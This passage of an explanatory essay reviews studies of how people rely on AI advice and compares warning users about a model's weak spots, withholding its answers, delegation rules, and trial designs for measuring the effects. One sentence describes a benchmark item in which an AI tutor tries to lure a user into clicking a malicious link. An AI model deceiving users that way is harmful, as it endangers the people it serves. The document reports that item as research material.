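*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether examining a model's faults helps people decide when to use it. The 234 participants, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They judged ten reviews, spent time on eight others, and then judged ten more. For each of the 20 main reviews, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer with ten words highlighted as an explanation, and answered again. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

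Between the two sets, three groups of about 60 people "debugged" the AI on the eight other reviews. They corrected any highlighting that seemed misleading and said whether the AI's answer was right, and the software then showed them what they had missed. One group saw the reviews in random order, one saw the AI's best work first, and one saw its worst work first. A control group of 57 judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback.

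After each set of ten, participants estimated how many of the AI's answers had been correct.

| Order of exercises | Estimate before debugging | Estimate after debugging | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.05 | 5.97 | 8 |
| Best work first | 5.92 | 6.07 | 8 |
| Worst work first | 6.00 | 5.64 | 8 |

Before doing any debugging, people underestimated the AI's accuracy by about two answers in ten, and no group's estimates improved significantly.

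Participants used the AI's advice no better after debugging, and possibly worse. Across the three debugging groups, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and the share of final answers that agreed with the AI fell from 68% to 66%. When participants first answered wrongly and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before debugging and 30% afterwards. When they were first right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time before debugging and 61% afterwards.

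The published averages also give the loss rate and the catch rate. The AI was right on exactly 80% of the reviews in both sets, and each review had two possible answers, so agreement with the AI equals 0.8 × (1 − loss rate) + 0.2 × (1 − catch rate). Combining this with the earlier formula for accuracy gives these approximate rates:

| | Loss rate before | Loss rate after | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
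|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three debugging groups | 28% | 32% | 48% | 43% |
| Worst work first | 26% | 32% | 43% | 43% |

People who first saw the AI's worst work later rejected more of its correct answers but did not catch more of its errors. We would expect this if an exercise lowers people's opinion of a model without helping them recognise its mistakes.

The evidence that debugging caused the change is weak. The fall in accuracy across the three debugging groups was statistically significant, but most of the other changes weren't. When He and colleagues compared all four groups, including the control, they found no significant difference in how much people's reliance or accuracy changed. Tiredness could explain part of the fall, since participants took 51 minutes on average to finish a study planned to last 30.

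Anchoring is the only proposed explanation for lost answers that the experiment tests directly, because the researchers assigned the order of the exercises at random. They found no significant effect of order. In the second set, 14 people who started with the AI's best work matched or beat its 80% accuracy without simply copying it, compared with 9 who started with its worst. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

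The evidence on overrated ability comes from an exploratory analysis in which He and colleagues split participants by their scores on the first ten reviews. The lowest-scoring quarter thought that the AI had got 4.7 of the ten right and that they had got 6.0 right with its help. In the top quarter, the estimates were 6.9 and 7.3. The researchers suggest that less competent people may overrate themselves and underrate the AI. However, participants were scored on answers they gave after seeing the AI's advice, so those who distrusted the AI and ignored its advice would have scored lower for that reason alone. Participants as a whole also judged their own performance quite well, estimating about 6.5 correct answers per set when the average was 6.4, but they were much further off about the AI.

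The experiment can't show whether people treat "often wrong" as "always wrong" or apply a warning too broadly, because the researchers never described a failure group.

He and colleagues recommend care in presenting an AI's weaknesses, since a bad first impression may anchor users and make them rely on the AI too little. They also say that their results don't prove debugging can't help. The advice is sensible, but the exercises had another fault that is easier to fix. The AI was wrong on four of the eight exercises but on only two in ten of the main reviews, so anyone who took the exercises as typical would have concluded that it was right half the time.

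### Errors on easy tasks

A warning may reveal that a model fails at something people find easy, such as adding up three prices. Users could find this more alarming than a failure on a hard task and stop trusting the model altogether. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce later use more than errors on hard tasks.

In the first phase, 577 adults in the United States watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of its results and bid to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Each new diagram had a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if their bid was at least that high. This rule gives people a reason to bid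 what they think using the tool is worth.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents |

More errors lowered the bids, but task difficulty made little difference. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25. The difference wasn't significant, and its standard error of about one cent makes a large effect unlikely. Errors on easy tasks did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard tasks. After five errors, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid clearly less if the errors had been on easy diagrams rather than hard ones. This comes from a follow-up analysis, so it needs confirming.

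Participants reacted less to the errors than the tool's success rates warranted. In the demonstration, the tool succeeded 90% of the time in the best condition and 50% in the worst. Someone who expected those rates to continue and wanted only to maximise average winnings would have bid 45 cents and 25 cents respectively, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents, and they were furthest below that standard for the most reliable tool. This comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could do it well.

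The researchers explain the missing effect by distinguishing *alignment*, how well a tool's failures match what users expect, from *clarity*, how sure users are of what the tool can do. Users expect errors on easy tasks less than errors on hard ones, but the two patterns were about equally easy to notice, so participants may have felt equally able to predict the tool. If so, an employer needn't hide an embarrassing weakness as long as users can easily recognise when it applies. But the experiment didn't test this explanation. Its main analysis also used bids on new diagrams of mixed difficulty, so it doesn't show whether people bid less only for the kind of diagram on which the tool had failed.

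### When a warning increases acceptance elsewhere

A warning that names the group where the AI is known to err may instead make users accept more of its answers outside that group. There was a hint of this in the cases without a warning in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. Which effect occurs probably depends partly on what users already believed.

Suppose the clerk knows that the model is right on 91.5% of all claims. The employer now warns that it is right on only 60% of handwritten claims, which make up a tenth of the total. Its accuracy on printed receipts must then be (91.5 − 0.1 × 60) / 0.9, or 95%, so the warning should make this clerk trust the model more on printed receipts. A clerk who had assumed that the model was almost perfect would learn only that it is worse than expected, and might reasonably begin to doubt it on printed receipts too.

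This may help explain why the results of the two hotel-review experiments differ in direction. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, while He and colleagues gave no figure and their participants thought it was right about 60% of the time. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and neither found a firm effect.

How clearly the failure group is separated from other cases should also matter. In an experiment in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022), people used a simulated smart home with several components, and one component's reliability dropped to 60% partway through. When a single voice spoke for the whole system, people's trust in every component changed. With four voices, trust fell only for the unreliable component. Clear separation between parts of a system seems to stop distrust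 from spreading. However, in both conditions people reduced their use of only the unreliable component, so a change in reported trust doesn't always mean a change in behaviour. The experiment is indirect evidence here because it varied a component's performance rather than testing a warning about it.

Predictable failures may also damage trust less than unpredictable ones. A survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), describes operators who learned to trust a low-competence unmanned ground vehicle as long as it behaved consistently. A warning could have a similar effect if nearly all the errors users see afterwards are of the kind it described.

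Research on alarms helps explain why those later errors matter. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which in this narrower sense means carrying on when it is silent. A warning shown with each handwritten receipt works like an alarm. The clerk complies by checking those claims and relies by accepting the answers on printed receipts, which carry no warning.

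Different experiences can weaken these two habits. The clerk who checks 100 handwritten claims will find that the model got 60 right. If the clerk took the warning to mean "this answer is wrong", the warnings on those 60 will look like false alarms, and the clerk may stop checking. Errors on printed receipts give the clerk a reason to distrust answers that carry no warning. A warning is therefore more likely to protect correct answers outside the group when few errors remain there and the clerk understands that a warning means an answer needs checking, not that it is wrong.

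### Stating strengths as well as weaknesses

The employer can complete the comparison by saying, "The model is right on 95% of printed receipts and 60% of handwritten ones." The clerk then knows how to treat both kinds of claim and is less likely to read the warning as a judgement on the whole model.

There is limited evidence for adding the model's strengths to the warning. People kept more correct answers when Behzad and colleagues showed them the AI's accuracy on similar cases, but no version of the experiment showed only the low figures, so we can't tell how much the high ones contributed. People can also apply a strength too widely, as they did with sociology and moral scenarios. The employer should therefore name the inputs where the model is strong as precisely as those where it is weak, and should not call it "generally reliable" on everything else unless test results support that.

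### Matching explanations to the user's trust

A warning stays the same however users react to it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested explanations that change with the user's trust. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 invented patients. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, which was 71% in most experiments and 64% in an overconfident version.

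Doctors' trust in the AI was strongly related to whether they accepted its diagnoses. When doctors disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

The researchers then had the AI add a few sentences supporting its answer when trust was at 4 or below, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Among cases where the person and the AI had disagreed, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13–31%, depending on the task and the AI. Counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10–23%. People made more accurate decisions with both kinds of explanation in the same session than with either alone.

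Showing supporting explanations all the time worked less well. It made doctors less accurate overall. On science questions with the 71% accurate AI, it also increased under-reliance when trust was low, possibly because people had by then seen many explanations for wrong answers.

A final test replaced the simulated AI with the language model Llama-3.1-8B and had 30 people in each condition.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | No added explanation | Explanation matched to trust |
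|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final decisions correct, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large effects, but part of them may come from time rather than the explanations' content. In the experiment on supporting explanations, people had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. A separate test found that a ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high, even without an explanation. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before it answered had little effect. The comparison groups may also differ, because an explanation that changes someone's trust also changes which of their later cases count as low-trust.

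The method is hard to use at work because most software doesn't measure how much a user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's recent record and other features of the session, but their best estimates correlated only at about 0.5 with people's ratings of their trust and were poor at identifying moments of very low or high trust.

A simpler version for failure-group warnings wouldn't need to estimate trust, although the experiments didn't test it. Software could show evidence for the model's answer whenever a user is about to reject an answer inside the group. If the clerk starts to overrule the model on a handwritten total, the screen could enlarge the total and show the digits that the model read. The clerk could then keep a correct answer that the warning alone would have led them to discard.

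### Keeping a record by topic

Gor and colleagues suggest showing users where an AI has succeeded and failed in their work together, for example "AI helped on 8/10 science questions". The clerk's screen could show a similar count for each type of receipt. Six successes out of ten on handwritten receipts would show the clerk that "often wrong" doesn't mean "always wrong", and a long run of successes on printed receipts would show that the warning doesn't apply to them.

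The tournament didn't test a display of this kind, but teams learned from experience without one. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams' success at choosing the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. Some of that improvement could have come from learning to judge the agents' explanations.

In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who were told the right answers adjusted their reliance to the model's overall accuracy within a small number of interactions. The researchers note that such prompt and clear feedback may be rare in practice. An accounts clerk may never hear whether a claim was decided correctly, so the employer would have to audit a random sample of claims to find out. If the employer instead scored the model only by how often the clerk agreed with it, a clerk who wrongly rejected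 good answers would see a low score and reject even more.

A record of only a few cases also deserves little attention. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. A model that happens to misread the first three handwritten receipts would start with a score of zero, and showing the clerk that score could create the first impression that He and colleagues warn about. The employer could avoid this by starting the record with the model's test results and adding audited claims as they come in.

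## Withholding the model's answer instead of warning about it

A warning leaves the model's answer on the screen, where a wrong answer can still mislead the clerk. The employer could instead hide the answer on every handwritten claim and have the clerk decide alone. This is a form of *selective prediction*, in which a system shows its answer only when it is likely to be reliable. The software can withhold answers for a known failure group or whenever the model's confidence is low.

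If the employer withheld the model's answers on handwritten claims, the clerk could no longer be misled by the 40 in every hundred that are wrong, but would also lose the help of the 60 that are correct.

If the system withholds its answers for a failure group, users decide those cases alone. Withholding is therefore better than a warning when users are more accurate alone than they are with the model's answer and a warning. In the earlier example, the warned clerk decided 76 of 100 handwritten claims correctly, by keeping 48 of the model's correct answers and fixing 28 of its errors. Suppose that clerks working alone correctly decide 30 of the 40 claims the model gets wrong. Withholding is then better only if they also correctly decide more than 46 of the other 60. Getting 50 of those right would bring their total to 80, four more than with the warning, while getting 40 right would bring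 it to 70, six fewer.

### Animals in photographs

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a system that sorts photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. A model scores how likely each photograph is to contain an animal. The system accepts the model's decision when the score is clearly high or low and passes the photograph to a person when the score falls between two thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds to give the best accuracy on past data while passing on about 1% of photographs. The model was 97.8% accurate on the photographs the system kept and 57.7% on those it passed on.

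They then asked 198 people, recruited online, to judge 80 of the photographs that the system had passed on, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The last two figures in the table follow from the published averages.

| Message with the photograph | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.4% |
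| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 58.9% |

The last message is much like a warning because it shows an answer and signals doubt about it. People did about 3 points better when they saw the signal without the answer.

Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 points where the model was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points where it was right. If those effects held at other levels of model accuracy, showing and hiding the prediction would work equally well when the model was right 63% of the time (8.7 / (8.7 + 5.1)). The model in the experiment was right only 50% of the time, so hiding its prediction was better overall. If clerks reacted the same way to a model that was 60% accurate on handwriting, hiding its answers there would raise their accuracy by less than half a point.

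### Clinicians and a model that defers

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested withholding the model's answer with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. About three quarters were doctors, and nearly all the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each clinician assessed nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and the long-term lung disease COPD, and a patient may have several of them or none. In each case, clinicians rated how likely each condition was and decided whether to give the standard treatment for it. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

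Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. On the other six, 125 clinicians saw a model's scores for all three conditions. The remaining 134 saw only the scores that the researchers considered reliable, and the message "the model defers to you" replaced the others. A clinician in this second group might see scores for heart failure and COPD but none for pneumonia in the same patient.

The study used a real model that was about 75% accurate over 135 predictions. The researchers chose by hand which 28 predictions to withhold. The model was right on only about 10% of these, compared with 91% of the other 107. This selection strongly favours withholding because it loses almost no correct answers, and a deployed system can't identify its errors so precisely.

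| On the 28 unreliable predictions | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly higher diagnostic accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%.)

Seeing the unreliable predictions made clinicians significantly less accurate. Withholding them restored almost all of the lost accuracy in diagnosis, but only 5 of the 12 points lost in treatment. The remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues report significance tests only against clinicians working alone, so it is also uncertain how much better it is to withhold the predictions than to show them.

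Withholding the model's answer reduced the harm from wrong advice by returning unneeded treatments to their unaided level. But clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, significantly more than the 31% they missed alone. Diagnoses changed similarly, though not significantly. Clinicians missed 46% of the conditions present, up from 39%, and wrongly diagnosed 21% of those absent, down from 28%. By the signal detection formulas, their ability to tell present conditions from absent ones barely changed (*d′* was 0.91 with withholding and 0.86 alone), but they required more evidence before making a diagnosis. In treatment, *d′* fell from 0.75 to 0.43, so greater caution can't fully explain the increase in missed treatments.

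Withholding may not have caused the extra missed treatments. Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or haste may have made them miss more later. They also missed about as many needed treatments when they saw the predictions as when the system withheld them. For a hospital, withholding the predictions looks better than showing them on these figures, since it prevents many unneeded treatments and adds almost no missed ones.

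Withholding some predictions didn't seem to make clinicians distrust the others. On the 107 reliable predictions, treatment accuracy was 76% for clinicians alone, 81% for those who saw every prediction and 83% for those who saw only the reliable ones. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73%, 75% and 77%, respectively.

The benefit of withholding predictions may depend on how readily people follow the model. Treatment accuracy among physician assistants and nurse practitioners fell from 66% to 48% when they saw the unreliable predictions, but was 61% when the system withheld them. Doctors' accuracy fell from 62% to 52% when they saw the predictions and was 54% when the system withheld them. These groups were too small for the researchers to test the differences.

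### What users infer from silence

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three reasons why clinicians missed more when the model deferred:

- They may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, much as people take a silent alarm to mean that all is well.
- The scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions.
- The deferral may have made the case seem harder and led them to reason more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Their average difficulty rating was 1.27 out of 4 with deferral and 1.17 without AI.

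The experiment can't separate these explanations. The third fits poorly with the wildlife study, because Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message helped there by making people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. The second could explain why the two studies differ, since each wildlife photograph had only one question and no other predictions to draw people's attention away.

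Explaining what a deferral means may not be enough. Before the AI cases began, clinicians in the withholding group had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against a condition, yet they still missed more conditions than clinicians working alone. Neither experiment told people why the model had deferred on a particular case. The clerk's screen could say, "The model often misreads handwriting, so please decide this claim yourself. This doesn't mean that anything is wrong with the claim." This message seems worth testing because it gives the clerk a timely reason for the deferral that is unrelated to the claim's validity.

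The employer should also withhold every answer in the group, whichever way the model decided. If the employer hid only the "within policy" answers on handwriting, because wrongly paying a claim costs more than wrongly refusing one, a clerk who noticed the pattern could infer the model's answer from its absence.

### When people can't take over

Withholding assumes that people can do the task where the model is weak. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this assumption with GPT-5-mini and 420 non-specialist online participants. The questions covered general and expert knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and spotting deception by AI assistants. On the main test set, the model was right on 68.9% of questions, while the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. Participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%. The best method of choosing between the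 two answers by confidence reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to show that this 0.4-point gain was real.

The researchers looked more closely at 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. It was right on 46 of them.

| Accuracy | Model right (46) | Model wrong (76) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown the model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
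| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

The model was wrong on most of these questions, but people working alone did worse. Withholding its answers would therefore have been a mistake, at least with these participants. Specialists might have done much better, particularly on the science questions.

Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which wasn't significant, and they still adopted one of its suggestions 61.0% of the time. Of those adopted answers, 22.0% were correct, presumably because the model's second suggestion was right. The researchers interpret the adoption rate as over-reliance, but there is no sign that the suggestions made people less accurate than they were alone, even on the questions the model got wrong.

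This differs from the result for clinicians, probably because the clinicians did better unaided. On the predictions chosen for being unreliable, clinicians alone made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time, so wrong advice could turn many correct decisions into wrong ones. The online participants were right on only 19.3% of the model's errors, so withholding its answer could protect only the few correct answers they would have reached alone.

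The study also found that the model's confidence on the deception questions was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so a system that withheld only low-confidence answers would have let many errors through. A known failure group can help because the software can withhold answers based on the kind of case, even when the model is confidently wrong.

### Giving people part of the task

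Another option is to ask people to answer only the parts of a question on which the model has low confidence. In the same study, GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, about one in five, and the model then combined everything into a final answer.

The purpose was to get people's own judgement without showing them the model's answer to the whole question. According to the paper's analysis, they didn't see the model's answers to the subtasks either, but according to its description of the interface, each subtask came with a proposed answer. Because of this inconsistency, the study can't show what hiding those answers achieves.

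Overall, subtasks didn't help, as the final answers were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people alone. The method did better on questions that required looking up several separate facts, where majority-vote accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, though there were only 20 of these questions. It failed on all 17 deception questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

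The work on expense claims is easier to divide between the clerk and the software. The clerk could do only the step where the model usually fails, typing in the total from a handwritten receipt without seeing the model's reading. The software could then check that amount against the policy.

### Deciding in advance who handles what

In *rule-based delegation*, people decide beforehand which kinds of case the model will handle. Lai, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, built tools that help people write rules for when to trust a content moderation model. They tested the approach in a randomised experiment with two datasets, one similar to the model's training data and one different. They report that it showed promise for improving the model's performance. Mozannar and colleagues present their IntegrAI algorithm as a way to learn such rules automatically.

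The employer could accept the model's answer on every printed claim and leave handwritten claims to the clerk. This prevents spillover, because the clerk can no longer overrule correct answers on printed receipts. But nobody would catch the model's 45 errors on those receipts.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), drawing on Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, also notes that rules cover both too much and too little relative to the reasons behind them. Under the handwriting rule, the clerk handles neat handwriting that the model reads well, and the model still decides claims with smudged print. The same paper lists a more flexible strategy, the *presumption*, which people follow until specified circumstances arise. The employer could let the model decide printed claims unless the receipt is smudged or in a foreign currency.

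### Choosing between the options

The employer could also ask for the clerk's decision before showing the model's answer. The clerk then forms an independent judgement and can still correct it after seeing the model's answer. But the clerk may stick to a wrong first answer, as people often did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. At least some of those datasets used this order.

If ordinary users can't correct the model's errors, as with smudged receipts, a specialist may be able to. An auditor with access to card statements might recover most of the amounts.

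| Option | Main gain | Main loss | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Users can still benefit from the model's correct answers | Wrong answers can still mislead, and users may reject correct ones | Warned users are more accurate in the group than unwarned users or people working alone |
| Withhold | Wrong answers can't mislead users | Users lose every correct answer in the group | People working alone are more accurate in the group than warned users |
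| Ask for the person's answer first | Users form their own judgement, and the model can still correct it | Every case takes longer, and users may cling to a wrong first answer | Users can often correct the model's errors and will change their minds when it is right |
| Route to a specialist | The specialist can fix errors that ordinary users can't | Higher cost and delay | The specialist is clearly more accurate in the group, and there are few enough cases to handle |

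## Testing a warning and keeping it accurate

The employer can best test its draft warning about handwriting with a trial that randomly assigns clerks to three groups. One group decides claims alone, one sees the model's answers, and one sees the same answers with the warning. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of the warning. The first group shows how well clerks do without the model, which the employer needs to know before choosing between adding the warning and withholding the model's answers. Assignment should be by clerk rather than by claim, because a clerk who has read the warning will still remember it on later claims.

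All three groups should judge the same claims, including some that resemble the failure group but don't belong to it, such as printed receipts in a typeface that looks like handwriting. Each kind of claim measures something different:

| | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Correct answers lost inside the group | Errors the warning should help clerks catch |
| Printed, resembling handwriting | Correct answers lost because clerks misapply the warning | Errors caught because clerks misapply the warning |
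| Other printed | Correct answers lost through spillover | Errors accepted because there was no warning |

The wrong answers should be ones the model actually gave, since invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The trial should also score clerks' decisions instead of asking them how carefully they checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes obviously broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it.

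### Comparing users with unaided reviewers

Including a group that works without the AI makes it possible to measure how much the AI helps. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) did this for court work. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment for the company suing, but must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The study randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without a tool built on GPT-4.1, which checks seven requirements and cites the relevant passages. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements and took 26% less time.

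Those averages don't show whether the tool also led students into errors. To find out, the researchers compared how often aided and unaided students answered correctly on the items where the tool was wrong. Aided students caught most of the tool's mistakes but generally did slightly worse on these items than unaided students. The difference estimates the harm from over-reliance, because it leaves out mistakes that students would have made anyway. The researchers made the same comparison on items where the tool was right to estimate how much students gained by following it, and the gains outweighed the losses.

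Comparing aided and unaided reviewers works better for totals than for single cases, because they are different people. Suppose two students are each right 78% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Even if neither uses the tool, the first will be right and the second wrong on about 17% of items. So a single case where the unaided student was right and the aided student was wrong is weak evidence that the tool misled anyone.

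The tool in the study was between 87% and 98% accurate, depending on the requirement, so only about 4 to 27 of its 204 recommendations for each requirement were wrong. That is too few to measure a catch rate precisely, so a trial of a warning usually has to include more errors than an ordinary sample contains.

When a student ran out of time, the software marked unfinished requirements as satisfied. In a trial of a warning, a default like this could be mistaken for a decision to accept or reject the model's answer, so it is better to count unfinished cases separately.

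### How much loss to allow

The employer should decide before the trial how large a rise in the loss rate is acceptable. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the warning gained 16 correct decisions on handwriting. The model was right on 855 printed receipts, so a 1.9-point rise in the loss rate there would cancel the gain. The employer might set the limit at 1 point, which would leave a little under half the gain.

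A trial that finds no significant rise in the loss rate doesn't show that the rise is below 1 point, because a small trial can easily miss a harmful change. The employer needs a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below the limit. Worledge and colleagues used a related test to check their tool for bias. They changed the defendants' names to suggest different races and genders, and showed that the tool's average accuracy differed by less than 2 points in either direction, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference.

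### How many clerks to test

An approximate formula gives the number of judgements needed in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected rates without and with the warning, and *d* is the rise to detect for the catch rate or the largest acceptable rise for the loss rate. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level (2.5% for the one-sided test of the loss rate).

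Suppose the employer expects the warning to raise the catch rate on handwriting from 40% to 60%. Then *n* is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 95 judgements of wrong answers in each group. Now suppose clerks reject 2% of correct answers on printed receipts with or without the warning, and the limit is a rise of 1 percentage point. Then *n* is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 3,080 judgements of correct answers in each group. In this example, ruling out the small harm takes over 30 times as many judgements as detecting the large benefit.

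The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, which isn't true when one clerk makes many of them. A suspicious clerk will reject a lot of answers and a trusting one very few, so 100 answers from one clerk tell the employer less than one answer from each of 100 clerks. To allow for this, multiply *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of judgements per clerk and ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how alike one person's answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different people and 1 if they are all the same. A pilot can provide an estimate. With ρ at 0.05:

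| | Judgements per clerk | Multiplier | Clerks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, handwritten | 20 | 1.95 | 10 |
| Loss rate, printed | 100 | 5.95 | 184 |
| Loss rate, printed | 400 | 20.95 | 162 |

Giving each clerk four times as many printed receipts hardly reduces the number of clerks needed, and few employers have 184 clerks available for each group. Setting the limit at 2 points would reduce that number to 46, but a 2-point rise would more than cancel the gain from the warning. It may be better to test every clerk before and after a period in which only some receive the warning, and compare how much the two groups change. This removes stable differences between clerks, and the unwarned clerks show how much people change without the warning. If the trial is still too small, the employer can introduce the warning for some clerks first and keep measuring.

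Judgements of the same case aren't independent either. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed the same 100 ear photographs. The model's main diagnosis was wrong on five of them, so there were 65 judgements of a wrong answer but only five different errors. Adding clinicians wouldn't show how people handle other errors. The researchers calculated confidence intervals that allow for the choice of photographs but not the choice of clinicians, and they acknowledge that they may have understated the uncertainty when comparing groups of clinicians.

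### When overall accuracy hides harm

Adding errors to a trial makes the catch rate easier to measure but makes overall accuracy misleading. Suppose the four kinds of claim in the table below each make up a quarter of the trial, while real claims occur in the proportions of the 1,000-claim example. Each claim has two possible answers.

| Claims | Effect of the warning | Share of trial | Share of real claims |
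|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, model wrong | 30 points more caught | 25% | 4% |
| Handwritten, model correct | 10 points more lost | 25% | 6% |
| Printed, model wrong | 5 points more caught | 25% | 4.5% |
| Printed, model correct | 3 points more lost | 25% | 85.5% |

In the trial, the warning raises accuracy by (30 − 10 + 5 − 3) / 4, or 5.5 points. To estimate its effect in real use, multiply each change by the share of real claims and add the results:

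0.04 × 30 − 0.06 × 10 + 0.045 × 5 − 0.855 × 3 = −1.7 points

The warning that looked successful in the trial would cause about 17 extra wrong decisions per thousand real claims. About four fifths of the correct answers lost would be on printed receipts, although printed receipts the model reads correctly made up only a quarter of the trial. The employer can easily do this reweighting as long as it reports the four results separately and knows how common each kind of claim is, which should be estimated from a random sample of real claims.

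Reweighting can't make up for a kind of case that the trial left out. Yi and colleagues excluded completely normal ears from their 100 photographs to avoid having too many of them, so their results can't show how often the model would lead a clinician to see disease in a normal ear.

It also assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rarer. Clerks who see the model fail on half of the trial's claims may become more suspicious than they would be at work, particularly if they learn the right answer after each claim. The employer can check this by giving some clerks a set with the usual number of errors and comparing their loss rate with the other clerks'.

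### Reading override records

Once a model is in use, the employer can record when clerks reject its answers. Two medical studies show that these records are easy to misread.

The clinicians in the ear study diagnosed the photographs first without the model's answers and then, three months later, with them. The main diagnosis had three options: a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the model's. Clinicians then accepted the model's answer in 395 of these readings and rejected it in 104. Their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of the rejections.

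Based on the published counts, between 64 and 69 of the other 71 rejections discarded a correct answer. The exact number depends on how often a clinician switched to a third diagnosis that turned out to be right. In the remaining rejections, the clinician and the model were both wrong, which was possible because there were three options. Professors were right after 11 of 26 rejections and senior residents after 14 of 30, but the less experienced junior residents were right after only 8 of 48.

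The 104 rejections still give an incomplete picture:

- They leave out 16 cases in which clinicians gave up their own diagnosis for a wrong one from the model.
- They also leave out 33 cases in which a clinician first agreed with a correct answer from the model and then gave a different one three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute these to ordinary variation in people's judgement, which is one reason a trial needs an unwarned group.
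- They don't show how much the model helped. Clinicians made 833 correct diagnoses alone and 1,171 with the model, though accepting every answer would have given 1,235.

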